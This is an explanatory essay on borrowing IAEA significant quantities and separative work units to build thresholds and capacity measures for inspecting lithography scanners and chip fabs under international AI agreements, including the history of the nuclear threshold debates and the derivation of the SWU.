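# Significant quantities and capacity units for lithography, modeled on IAEA thresholds and separative work units

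## Nuclear safeguards and chip lithography in brief

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, records and measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. On 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. A significant quantity is an amount of nuclear material with which nobody can rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made, for instance 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A separative work unit (SWU) measures how much isotope separation an enrichment plant performs.

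Lithography is the step in chipmaking where a machine called a scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. All chips that train and run advanced AI go through this step. If states agreed to limit AI and check one another's chip production, their inspectors would want two things that nuclear inspectors already have: an amount that they must not fail to detect, and a measure of how fast a given factory could produce it.

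### What safeguards verify

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state should have declared but didn't. The IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary refers to "credible assurances", not certainty, and to deterring states through the risk of early detection.

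Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that "diversion" has no special meaning in safeguards and keeps its ordinary sense of putting something to a different use. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA counts as diversion any removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for the manufacture of nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon, as Carlson points out, and without the phrase "purposes unknown" they would face a standard of proof that they could almost never meet. On Carlson's reading, the evidence must still make diversion more likely than not, and the IAEA must look seriously into any reasonable explanation the state offers. The standard agreement also allows the IAEA's governing board to report a state when inspectors cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

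All of this would apply fairly well to chips. An inspector who found 400 wafers missing from a factory's records would not also have to find the secret data center.

The IAEA has a separate term, "misuse", for undeclared production at a declared site. Its example is an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor to produce plutonium. The equivalent in a chip factory is running undeclared wafers through a declared scanner. For chips, it is simpler to use "diversion" for both missing wafers and missing machine time, since both can result in uncounted AI chips.

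### Why a verifier needs three numbers

An IAEA bulletin gives the objective of safeguards under the treaty as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". Applying this objective requires one number for how much material is significant and another for how soon inspectors should notice a diversion. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that the IAEA combines the two in the principle that inspectors should visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits.

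The third number is a rate, and it matters wherever a plant can make the sensitive material as well as store it. Call the amount *A*, the rate at which the plant can produce it *r*, and the time needed to turn the product into something usable *c*. A cheat who takes the plant's whole output, and waits until the full amount is in hand before converting it, needs

*t* = *A* / *r* + *c*

from start to finish. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the amount is 100 units, the plant makes 25 units a month, and conversion takes one month. Then *t* is five months. If inspectors come once a year and the cheat begins the day after a visit, the next visit falls seven months too late. Double the plant's capacity and *t* drops to three months, though neither the threshold nor the conversion time has changed.

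Inspectors need all three quantities. Without *A*, they can't tell an alarming loss from a bookkeeping error. Without *r*, they would treat a pilot line and a giant factory alike, and without *c*, they would not know how much warning a discovery gives them. Uranium enrichment uses SWU to measure the rate. Lithography would need an equivalent unit, and the choice of unit depends on how a factory makes a chip.

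### From mask to accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon that is 300 mm across in modern plants. The designers have already divided the circuit into a stack of layers, and a mask maker has written each layer's pattern onto at least one mask, a flat plate that works roughly like a photographic negative.

The fab coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film, and loads it into the scanner. The scanner sweeps a narrow slit of light across the mask while the mask and wafer move in step, and the optics shrink the mask's pattern, usually to a quarter of its size, and project it onto the wafer. A *field exposure* is one such projection onto one rectangle of the wafer. The rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 mm on most machines. It can hold several phone chips, but a big AI die can nearly fill it. The scanner repeats the exposure on dozens of rectangles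 until it has covered the wafer. A *wafer pass* is one wafer's full trip through the scanner.

The scanner produces only a pattern in the resist. The fab develops the resist, then uses a plasma to etch away the material underneath wherever the resist is gone. Other machines deposit films, implant atoms or polish the surface flat. The result is a *wafer layer*, one finished pattern layer on one wafer. A layer often takes a single pass through the scanner, but when the pattern is too fine for the machine, the fab splits it over two or more passes (multi-patterning). The number of passes can therefore differ from the number of layers on the same wafer. An advanced processor has dozens of layers, and the wafer returns to the scanners repeatedly over a period of months.

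After the last layer, the fab tests the wafer and saws it into dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. A working die can't be used on its own, so a packaging plant mounts one or more of these logic dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connects them on a common base. The memory stacks also consist of dies, which other companies make in their own fabs with their own scanners. The finished package is an *accelerator*, which data centers buy by the thousand.

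The order of the steps matters to an inspector because stolen hardware is easier to use the closer it is to completion. A stolen accelerator is ready to install, but a stolen die still needs memory and a packaging line, and a half-printed wafer is of little use to a thief without a fab to finish it.

### EUV and DUV scanners

Advanced fabs use two kinds of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners of the relevant type work at a wavelength of 193 nanometers (nm), extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners at 13.5 nm. Wavelength matters because of a standard rule in optics:

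smallest printable feature ≈ *k*₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and *k*₁ is a factor for the printing process that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of EUV scanners, gives a resolution of 13 nm for its NXE machines, which have an NA of 0.33, and 8 nm for its newer EXE machines, which have an NA of 0.55. Both figures correspond to a *k*₁ of a little over 0.3. The best DUV scanners, called immersion scanners, reach an NA of 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Even with *k*₁ reduced to about 0.27, their resolution in a single exposure is roughly 38 nm.

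So EUV can print in one pass features that DUV needs several passes to print, or can't print at all. ASML's customers still use DUV alongside EUV, with EUV for the most intricate layers of a chip and DUV for the rest, and ASML expects them to need both for many years. A wafer of AI chips from a leading fab will therefore have gone through both kinds of machine.

The market for DUV scanners is slightly more open. ASML dominates it, but the Japanese firm Nikon also sells immersion machines, and China has now started making them. A company named Shanghai Aishengna leads the Chinese effort, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Chinese output is still small, at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to James (2026) in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking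 machines in major breakthrough*. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year.

EUV is further off for China. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* relays a Reuters report that a first working prototype existed in early 2025, but it had produced no chips by August 2026. In October, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. The experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within the next decade.

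The recent history of export controls suggests that inspectors need to watch DUV machines as well as EUV machines. The United States and its allies have kept EUV scanners out of China, but the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how the chipmaker SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have been buying older immersion DUV machines and repurposing them. According to heise online, EUV is so far the only technology that can *economically* mass-produce complex chips from the 5-nanometer generation on. A state that wants the chips badly enough may use DUV despite the economics, so any accounts that leave out DUV would miss that capacity.

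### Why anyone would inspect a fab

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) centers on the idea that states' ability to reach an agreement on AI may depend on whether they can verify it. Much of the writing on verification begins with hardware because software is hard to inspect and easy to copy, while chips are physical objects and few places can make the advanced ones.

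Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow, while covert data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, which lets several smaller data centers replace a very large one. They propose locating every AI chip at some starting point, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fabs, and then tracking it with cameras or security features on the chip itself. If a fab can produce chips that are never registered, the scheme will miss them.

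The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. According to notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which perhaps two or three plants can run, and two or three companies dominate HBM production. The notes call for monitoring HBM production, logic-die fabrication and everything downstream, along with key inputs such as EUV scanners. They also call for stricter rules on selling chipmaking equipment, including scanners, than on selling chips, because an AI chip is useful for a few years while a fab can keep producing for many. A state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then leave.

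Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) make the most direct proposal to count scanners. Their paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centers, including inspections of chip fabs. They argue that an inspector who finds EUV machines in a plant knows roughly what kind of chips it can make, and that the number of lithography machines, or even the floor area, could put an upper bound on how many chips it can make. Inspectors could also take sample chips midway through production to check whether the design includes any control features the parties have agreed on.

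A count of scanners puts a ceiling on chip output, because a scanner can expose only so many wafers a day, each wafer needs a certain number of passes, and each finished wafer holds only so many dies. The count doesn't set a minimum, since the same scanner can print phone processors, and a plant that could make a million accelerators a year may be making none. The ceiling also holds only for machines that inspectors know about, and Wasil and colleagues name hidden manufacturing capacity as the way to evade this kind of inspection. They don't specify what unit the ceiling should be in.

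### What exists and what doesn't

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the closest study of the IAEA's methods as a model for AI. Krawec took 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, looked for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing hardware, and judged the counterparts' technical, institutional, political and temporal feasibility. Krawec discusses three of them in full. A shared database of open-source information is rated highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and voluntary reporting by AI developers is rated moderately feasible. The third is the one that matters for material accounts. It is based on the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemizes all the material it holds. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential list of the hardware in a data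 center, rated low in feasibility because no existing authority could demand one.

That inventory begins only after the accelerators have arrived, and it doesn't cover wafers, scanners or machine time. Krawec proposes no threshold for how many missing chips should count as serious, but notes that "verification only truly works within a system that has established formal benchmarks" and that AI has no such standards yet. The published proceedings cite an Appendix A containing the full mapping of the 24 tools but do not include it.

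Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, comes closest to discussing a significant quantity for AI, and is skeptical. Kamel argues that a significant quantity of computing power "will always be a moving target" because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. This is a real difference from plutonium, but it is a stronger argument against a permanent threshold than against a dated one with a procedure for revising it.

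Even the objects to be counted lack a settled definition. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty includes lithography, etching, deposition and packaging tools in its list of chip manufacturing equipment, but leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to a future annex.

There are published proposals to inspect fabs, track chips and use the number of scanners as a bound. No state or international body appears to have adopted a significant quantity for chips or scanner output, or a capacity unit for lithography comparable to the SWU, and none of these proposals gives a figure for either. The lithography thresholds and inspection intervals calculated below illustrate how such figures would work under stated assumptions.

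## How the IAEA sets and uses the significant quantity

An inspector who finds one significant quantity missing has not shown that anyone can build a bomb with it. By the IAEA's definition, the quantity marks roughly the point from which nobody can rule a bomb out. The 2022 glossary, which has no legal status of its own, lists these values:

| Class | Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
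| Direct-use | Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Direct-use | Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Direct-use | Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Indirect-use | Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural uranium, or 20 t of depleted uranium |
| Indirect-use | Thorium | 20 t of thorium |

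In its figures for enriched uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. At 90 percent enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium, and at 20 percent it is contained in 125 kg. For plutonium, the IAEA counts the whole element, whatever its mix of isotopes. Uranium-233 forms when thorium is irradiated in a reactor.

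### Direct use, indirect use and losses

Direct-use material can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or transmutation (the conversion of one isotope into another in a reactor). All other nuclear material is indirect-use. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel counts as direct-use, even though extracting it requires a chemical plant. Its threshold is 8 kg, the same as for pure plutonium metal, but the IAEA assumes a longer conversion time to account for the extra work.

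Indirect-use uranium has a higher threshold to allow for the uranium-235 that an enrichment plant leaves in its waste, but the allowance is generous. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) gives the example of 375 kg of uranium at 20 percent enrichment, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Further enrichment turns it into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for three direct-use significant quantities. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235. If the plant's waste is 0.3 percent uranium-235, about 41 kg reaches the product, or 1.6 direct-use quantities. The number of potential bombs in one significant quantity of indirect-use material therefore depends on the material's initial enrichment.

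The values also include the material that a weapon maker would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacturing, which is one reason the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses. A critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. It depends on shape, density and surroundings, so compressing the metal with explosives lowers it. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, give 6.1 kg as the plutonium content of the Nagasaki bomb. The 8 kg threshold would leave 1.9 kg, nearly a quarter, for losses in making that bomb.

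Moore is clearly right to object when people call the significant quantity the minimum needed for a weapon, as they often do. Others, including Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists in a November 2025 article, describe it as roughly the amount for one Nagasaki-like weapon. Moore objects to this too, but the comparison is a fair guide to where the numbers came from.

### Where the numbers came from

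In the 1960s only states that had built nuclear weapons knew from experience how much material a weapon needed. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) explains that the IAEA therefore relied on a 1967 United Nations report about the effects of nuclear weapons and the cost of acquiring them. Its experts estimated that a warhead of about 20 kilotons, roughly the yield at Nagasaki, would take about 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. They took both figures from a Swedish study and used them in an annex to estimate the cost of a plausible arsenal, not the smallest amount of material that could explode. The later dispute is largely about that difference.

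The standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s called for timely detection of "significant quantities" but gave no numbers. Cochran recounts that the IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, had the job of supplying them. The group decided that four things needed a number: the significant quantity, the time to detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it submitted its estimates, which it described as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections rather than requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms.

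According to Rosenthal and colleagues, basing the significant quantity on a single weapon, the first a state would own, was a policy choice, since neither physics nor the agreement determined the number. The choice fits a treaty that forbids even one weapon. If the IAEA had based the threshold on ten weapons, the same physics would have given about 80 kg of plutonium.

Some of this history is still unclear. Lyman's article is about a cable, declassified after nearly 50 years, that explains part of the system's "murky origins", a phrase reproduced in Salisbury CND's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025). The values have barely changed. The IAEA's first glossary, published in 1980, already had the 25 kg and 75 kg figures for uranium-235.

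### The quantity component of the inspection goal

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote its Safeguards Criteria, which set what inspectors do at each type of facility and how often. Under the criteria, every facility has an inspection goal with two components. The timeliness component concerns the sudden removal of a significant quantity. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough work to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over a *material balance period*, the time between two physical inventories. They must also be able to conclude that the facility has not secretly produced or separated direct-use material in that time.

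The period is usually a year, according to Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department. He adds that, in practice, the IAEA gave the quantity component more weight than timeliness when it judged its own performance.

The threshold works as a rate because it applies to a set period. The goal at a plutonium plant is to detect the loss of 8 kg *per year*, so a state that removed 4 kg a year would have 8 kg after two years without ever reaching the threshold. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), from the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, notes that however small a diversion the IAEA sets out to detect in a given period, a state can take the same amount over a longer one. The report still sees value in such a goal because it slows the state down.

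The significant quantity also determines how many items inspectors measure. Suppose a store holds *N* identical cans, a cheat empties *d* of them, and an inspector opens *n* at random. Each empty can escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*) to the power *d*. If the inspector wants to catch the theft with probability *P*, the sample has to be about

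*n* = *N* × (1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*d*))

The threshold determines *d*, the number of cans that add up to one significant quantity. In a hypothetical store of 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium each, a threshold of 8 kg makes *d* 8, and inspectors must open 50 cans for a 90 percent chance of detection. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA's actual targets range from 20 to 90 percent depending on the material, and weapons physics does not dictate these percentages.

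The same sample can also detect smaller thefts, though less reliably. An inspector who opens 50 of the 200 cans has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one empty can if the cheat emptied four, and a 25 percent chance if the cheat emptied only one. These figures assume that the cheat empties whole cans. Detecting the removal of a little material from each can would require more precise measurements.

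Since the 2000s the IAEA has moved from uniform rules for each type of facility toward a separate plan for each state. These plans still use the significant quantity. Analysts map the "acquisition paths" open to a state, which the IAEA defines as sequences of steps leading to one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. A typical target is a minimum probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time.

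### The case for lower values

Cochran and Paine, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA in August 1994 to cut its direct-use values about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg for uranium-235. They start from the Nagasaki bomb, which yielded about 20 kilotons with 6.1 kg of plutonium, and estimate that the same design would yield 1 kiloton with 3 kg. A designer who can compress the metal further needs only about 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium for 1 kiloton, and 3 kg or 5 kg, respectively, for 20 kilotons. They cite American tests from 1951 that reached about 1 kiloton, one with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and another with 5 to 6 kg of highly enriched uranium.

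The IAEA acknowledged that advanced techniques could reduce the amount of material needed for a bomb, but treated them as special cases, available to states with nuclear weapons. Cochran and Paine reply that safeguards also cover countries with highly sophisticated nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, and that much of the key design information is now public. They also object to raising the threshold to allow for manufacturing losses, since a weapon maker could recover much of the scrap. They argue that the threshold should be considerably below the amount needed for one bomb, because a state can take material from several places at once.

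American agencies use lower figures than the IAEA, but for different purposes. In a 2001 list of declassified facts quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, the US Energy Department stated that 4 kg of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive device. Moore calls this the department's significant quantity and attributes its difference from the IAEA's figure to different assumptions about the adversary. In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, applied its strictest security and accounting rules starting at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235.

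| Source of the figure | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 8 kg | 25 kg | Planning inspections of states |
| US Energy Department | 4 kg | No equivalent figure given | Amount sufficient for one device |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2 kg | 5 kg | Strictest rules for licensees |
| Cochran and Paine | 1 kg | 3 kg | Proposed significant quantity |

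Moore also cites a 2016 article in which Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the values for different materials with national regulators' categories. They concluded that the present values may leave some materials under-regulated while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. Unlike Cochran and Paine's complaint, this would justify raising some values as well as lowering others.

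Newer criticism concerns the boundary between the two classes. Many small reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and 20 percent and falls just on the indirect-use side. In June 2024 Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues argued in *Science* that HALEU can be used directly in a weapon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). If they are right, the 75 kg threshold and the long conversion time behind it are both too lax for this material. The American Nuclear Society published a rebuttal that September. According to NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, both sides agreed that it should evaluate the risk. In January 2025 its administrator was finalizing plans for a National Academies study, according to IPFM's *NNSA to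 ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

The IAEA also has a unit that doesn't jump this way, the *effective kilogram*. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 19 percent counts as 3.6 and 100 kg at 21 percent as 4.4. Safeguards agreements use the unit for legal purposes, such as deciding whether a site counts as a facility. Its ratio to the significant quantity varies by material. One significant quantity is 1 effective kilogram as natural uranium, 3 as reactor fuel at 4 percent, 8 as plutonium and 22.5 as uranium at 90 percent.

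### What the IAEA and others replied

Bruno Pellaud, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, replied to Cochran and Paine in September 1994. He wrote that the IAEA had reviewed the values repeatedly, weighing the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found insufficient justification for a change each time. He added that detection is a continuum, with some probability of catching a diversion of any size. The can example supports this point, but a 25 percent chance of detection offers little reassurance if one can is enough for a bomb.

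In a newspaper report that Cochran and Paine reprint, IAEA spokesman David Kyd acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. The members preferred the higher values partly because of cost. The IAEA was spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities, and Kyd thought the cost could easily double if inspectors had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the IAEA had worked under a policy of no real budget growth since 1985 and could not keep taking on new duties without becoming less effective.

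Outside experts disagreed about whether to lower the significant quantity. Carson Mark, a former leader of weapons design at Los Alamos, agreed that sophisticated designers could manage with less but doubted that terrorist groups could, and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His doubt about terrorists seems irrelevant to IAEA safeguards, which exist to monitor states. The physicist Richard Garwin wanted the plutonium value lowered to 4 kg at most. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., whose British parent company separated plutonium from spent fuel, suspected that the real aim of a lower value was to shut down her industry, since plants would have to refit everything to measure smaller quantities.

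The critics have the better case on the literal wording of the definition. If 4 kg is enough for one device, nobody can exclude the possibility of making one with that amount. Pellaud's and Kyd's strongest replies concern what inspection can achieve at a price the members will pay. Those limits are a sensible basis for a planning figure, but relying on them makes the published definition misleading. Moore, who is sympathetic to the IAEA, accepts that there is an arguable "hole" if a state can divert enough for a weapon without detection.

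### Would half the quantity mean twice the inspections?

For much of the system, lowering the plutonium value from 8 to 4 kg wouldn't necessarily require inspections about twice as often, although Moore writes that it would. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the timeliness goals determine how often inspectors visit. The goal for plutonium in spent fuel is three months, so inspectors visit reactors four times a year. The IAEA derived that goal from how long it takes to turn spent fuel into weapon parts, which depends mainly on the form of the material. With a threshold of 4 kg the goal would still be three months, unless the smaller batch were much quicker to process, a possibility Cochran raises for large reductions.

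A lower threshold would increase the work per visit. In the store with 200 cans, a threshold of 4 kg would raise the number of cans the inspector has to open from 50 to 87, and Cochran and Paine's 1 kg would raise it to 180.

Moore's rule holds, or nearly holds, in some cases. A laboratory with 5 kg of plutonium cannot lose a significant quantity today but could if the threshold were 4 kg, and Cochran and Paine expected small stocks like this to need more frequent inspection. They also describe a fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment and the operator can measure it only to within 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. The IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out when the uncertainty reached the threshold. That would take a little over five years with a threshold of 8 kg and eight months with a threshold of 1 kg, so the interval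 shrinks exactly in proportion to the threshold.

Plants that need time to produce the material fall in between. In the formula *t* = *A*/*r* + *c*, the amount *A* affects only the production time. With the invented figures used earlier (100 units, 25 units a month, one month for conversion), halving *A* shortens the total from five months to three, so inspectors would have to visit about 1.7 times as often. The ratio approaches two only when conversion takes almost no time. For a store that already holds the whole amount, production time is zero and the interval doesn't change.

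Because a chip factory makes new chips, the size of the threshold would affect its inspection schedule more than it affects a plutonium store's. Cochran notes that inspections have been less frequent than the IAEA's goals imply because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

### What lets the number work

The IAEA still uses the 8 kg figure even though its own spokesman admitted that it is too high, so the agency must have reasons other than accuracy for keeping it.

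Part of the explanation is that physics limits the range of disagreement. No designer can produce a nuclear explosion with less than a certain mass of material, and the whole dispute over plutonium is about values between about 1 and 8 kg. Computing hardware has no such minimum, because half as many accelerators can often do the same calculation in about twice the time. Negotiators would therefore have to pick a cutoff and defend it on other grounds.

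The significant quantity is meaningful because it is based on the assumption that a state has no nuclear weapons, so one significant quantity represents the step to its first. The states most likely to sign an agreement on AI already own many accelerators, so a threshold for chips would need to be tied to some other event, such as a training run of a size the parties had agreed to forbid. It would also have to count *undeclared* hardware, since the declared stock is already large.

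It has also helped that the significant quantities have been stable. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, an analysis for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington think tank, found the detection goals unchanged some fifteen years after a critical review in 1990, although the IAEA no longer applied them universally. The 2022 glossary still lists the same quantities. Bomb designers' skills and public knowledge changed over those decades, so some of this stability came from the IAEA's decision not to revise the table. The IAEA could leave it unchanged because a bomb needs some minimum amount of plutonium. Kamel's objection that a threshold for computing power would keep moving is much more serious where no such limit exists.

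Finally, the member states accept the number. The IAEA applied the same values and the same model inspection plans to every state, which let it avoid charges of discrimination and made its results comparable. The drawback is that the table has become very hard to change. Repeated reviews have left it as it was, and Moore expects any new attempt to become a fight over money. The right value for chips would change within a few years, so a threshold that the parties could revise only by renegotiating the whole agreement would soon be out of date. They would have to agree on a revision procedure at the same time as the number.

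## How separative work measures enrichment capacity

Kilograms of product are a poor measure of what an enrichment plant can do. In a 1983 book on enrichment, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes a plant that could make 235 tonnes of reactor fuel a year at 3 percent uranium-235 or, with its machines rearranged, 4.4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium a year at 90 percent. SIPRI rates the plant at 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year in both cases. Separative work capacity can serve as the rate *r* in the formula *t* = *A*/*r* + *c* because it doesn't change when the operator changes the product.

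### Mass balance and value

An enrichment plant takes in *F* kilograms of uranium as feed and splits it into *P* kilograms of enriched product and *T* kilograms of depleted waste, called tails. No uranium disappears, and no uranium-235 disappears either:

*F* = *P* + *T*

*F* × (feed fraction) = *P* × (product fraction) + *T* × (tails fraction)

The fractions are the shares of uranium-235 in each stream. Combining the two equations gives the feed needed per kilogram of product:

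*F* / *P* = (product fraction − tails fraction) / (feed fraction − tails fraction)

These equations say nothing about effort. For that, physicists assign each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its uranium-235 fraction *x*:

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = *P* × V(product) + *T* × V(tails) − *F* × V(feed)

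V is a pure number, so separative work is measured in kilograms, and a thousand SWU make one tonne. All masses refer to uranium alone, although the plant handles it as uranium hexafluoride gas, which is 67.6 percent uranium by weight. Barzashka and Oelrich warn in *Separation Theory* that IAEA reports usually give feed rates for the gas, so anyone calculating separative work from them has to convert to uranium mass first.

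The word "value" is misleading here. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so a kilogram of natural uranium has a value of 4.87, while a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent has a value of only 1.76, even though it is worth far more to a buyer. The function makes sense only when the product and the tails are counted together.

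### Why the function has this shape

Take a small separating element, such as a single centrifuge, that divides its feed into two equal streams. It raises the uranium-235 fraction by a small amount *d* in one stream and lowers it by *d* in the other. Its credit is

(*F*/2) × V(*x* + *d*) + (*F*/2) × V(*x* − *d*) − *F* × V(*x*)

The credit comes entirely from the bend in the graph of V, because if the graph were a straight line, the gain in one stream would cancel the loss in the other. For small *d*, the credit is about (*F*/2) × *d*² × V″(*x*), where V″ (the second derivative) measures how sharply the graph bends at *x*.

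The size of *d* depends on the gas. A centrifuge changes the *ratio* of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about the same percentage whatever mixture it holds. If it changes the ratio by a small share *g*, the fraction *x* changes by about *g* × *x*(1 − *x*). Putting this in place of *d* gives

credit ≈ (*F*/2) × *g*² × [*x*(1 − *x*)]² × V″(*x*)

The designers of the unit wanted a credit that depends on the machine and not on the gas, so *x* must drop out. This happens only if V″(*x*) equals 1/[*x*(1 − *x*)]², and the V given above has this second derivative. Adding a linear function to V doesn't change the result, because the linear terms cancel. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, derives the same condition for streams of unequal size.

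Suppose an element processes 1,000 kg and shifts the ratio by 2 percent each way. The fraction moves by 0.014 of a percentage point with natural uranium and by 0.5 of a point, 35 times as far, with a half-and-half mixture. The separative work is 0.2 SWU in both cases.

SIPRI explains that scientists in the early 1940s gave up entropy as an alternative to separative work because a separating element's rating would have depended on its place in the plant. Entropy, a measure of disorder, falls when a mixture separates, but the same element produces a large change in entropy near 50 percent concentration and a tiny one near 0 or 100 percent.

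The physical justification for the unit is weaker than its wide use suggests. *SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein 2009) traces the unit to an unpublished 1941 paper by Paul Dirac and a 1942 paper by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. Fuchs and Peierls start from entropy and divide by *x*(1 − *x*), arguing that the machine does useful work only on pairs of unlike molecules. Bernstein objects that a centrifuge doesn't work on pairs, and writes of this step, "I cannot explain what I do not understand." He is more comfortable with a later derivation from free energy, but notes that it gives a theoretical minimum far below the work a real centrifuge does.

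His objection matters if separative work is supposed to be a quantity of energy, but much less if it is used to rate capacity. A capacity rating only has to be independent of composition, which Glaser makes part of the definition. The energy used per SWU depends on the technology. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts it at 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours for modern centrifuges and about 2,400 for the older gaseous diffusion plants, which pushed the gas through porous barriers.

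### Adding the work of many machines

One machine enriches uranium only a little, so operators connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched stream forward and its depleted stream back. The plant's total separative work is the sum over all stages. In that sum, the value of each stream between stages is added once as an output and subtracted once as an input, so these values cancel and only those of the plant's feed, product and tails remain.

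This cancellation would work with any value function. The special form of V also makes each machine's rating constant wherever it sits, so an inspector can estimate a plant's capacity by counting machines. Glaser rates the P-1, an aluminum centrifuge based on early Dutch designs, at 2 to 3 SWU a year, and the TC-21 from the European company Urenco at about 100. A thousand P-1s at 2.5 SWU each plus ten TC-21s at 100 each have a capacity of 3,500 SWU a year.

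In SIPRI's two versions of the 1,000-tonne plant, making reactor fuel takes 68 stages and making weapons-grade uranium takes 210, but the total flow of gas through all the stages is the same.

The sum is exact only in an ideal cascade, where streams of different composition never mix. Mixing undoes separation that the cascade has already done. An ideal cascade would need a different size for every stage, so builders approximate it with blocks of identical stages. In SIPRI's example, a cascade made of a single block loses just over half of its separative work when it produces uranium enriched to 90 percent.

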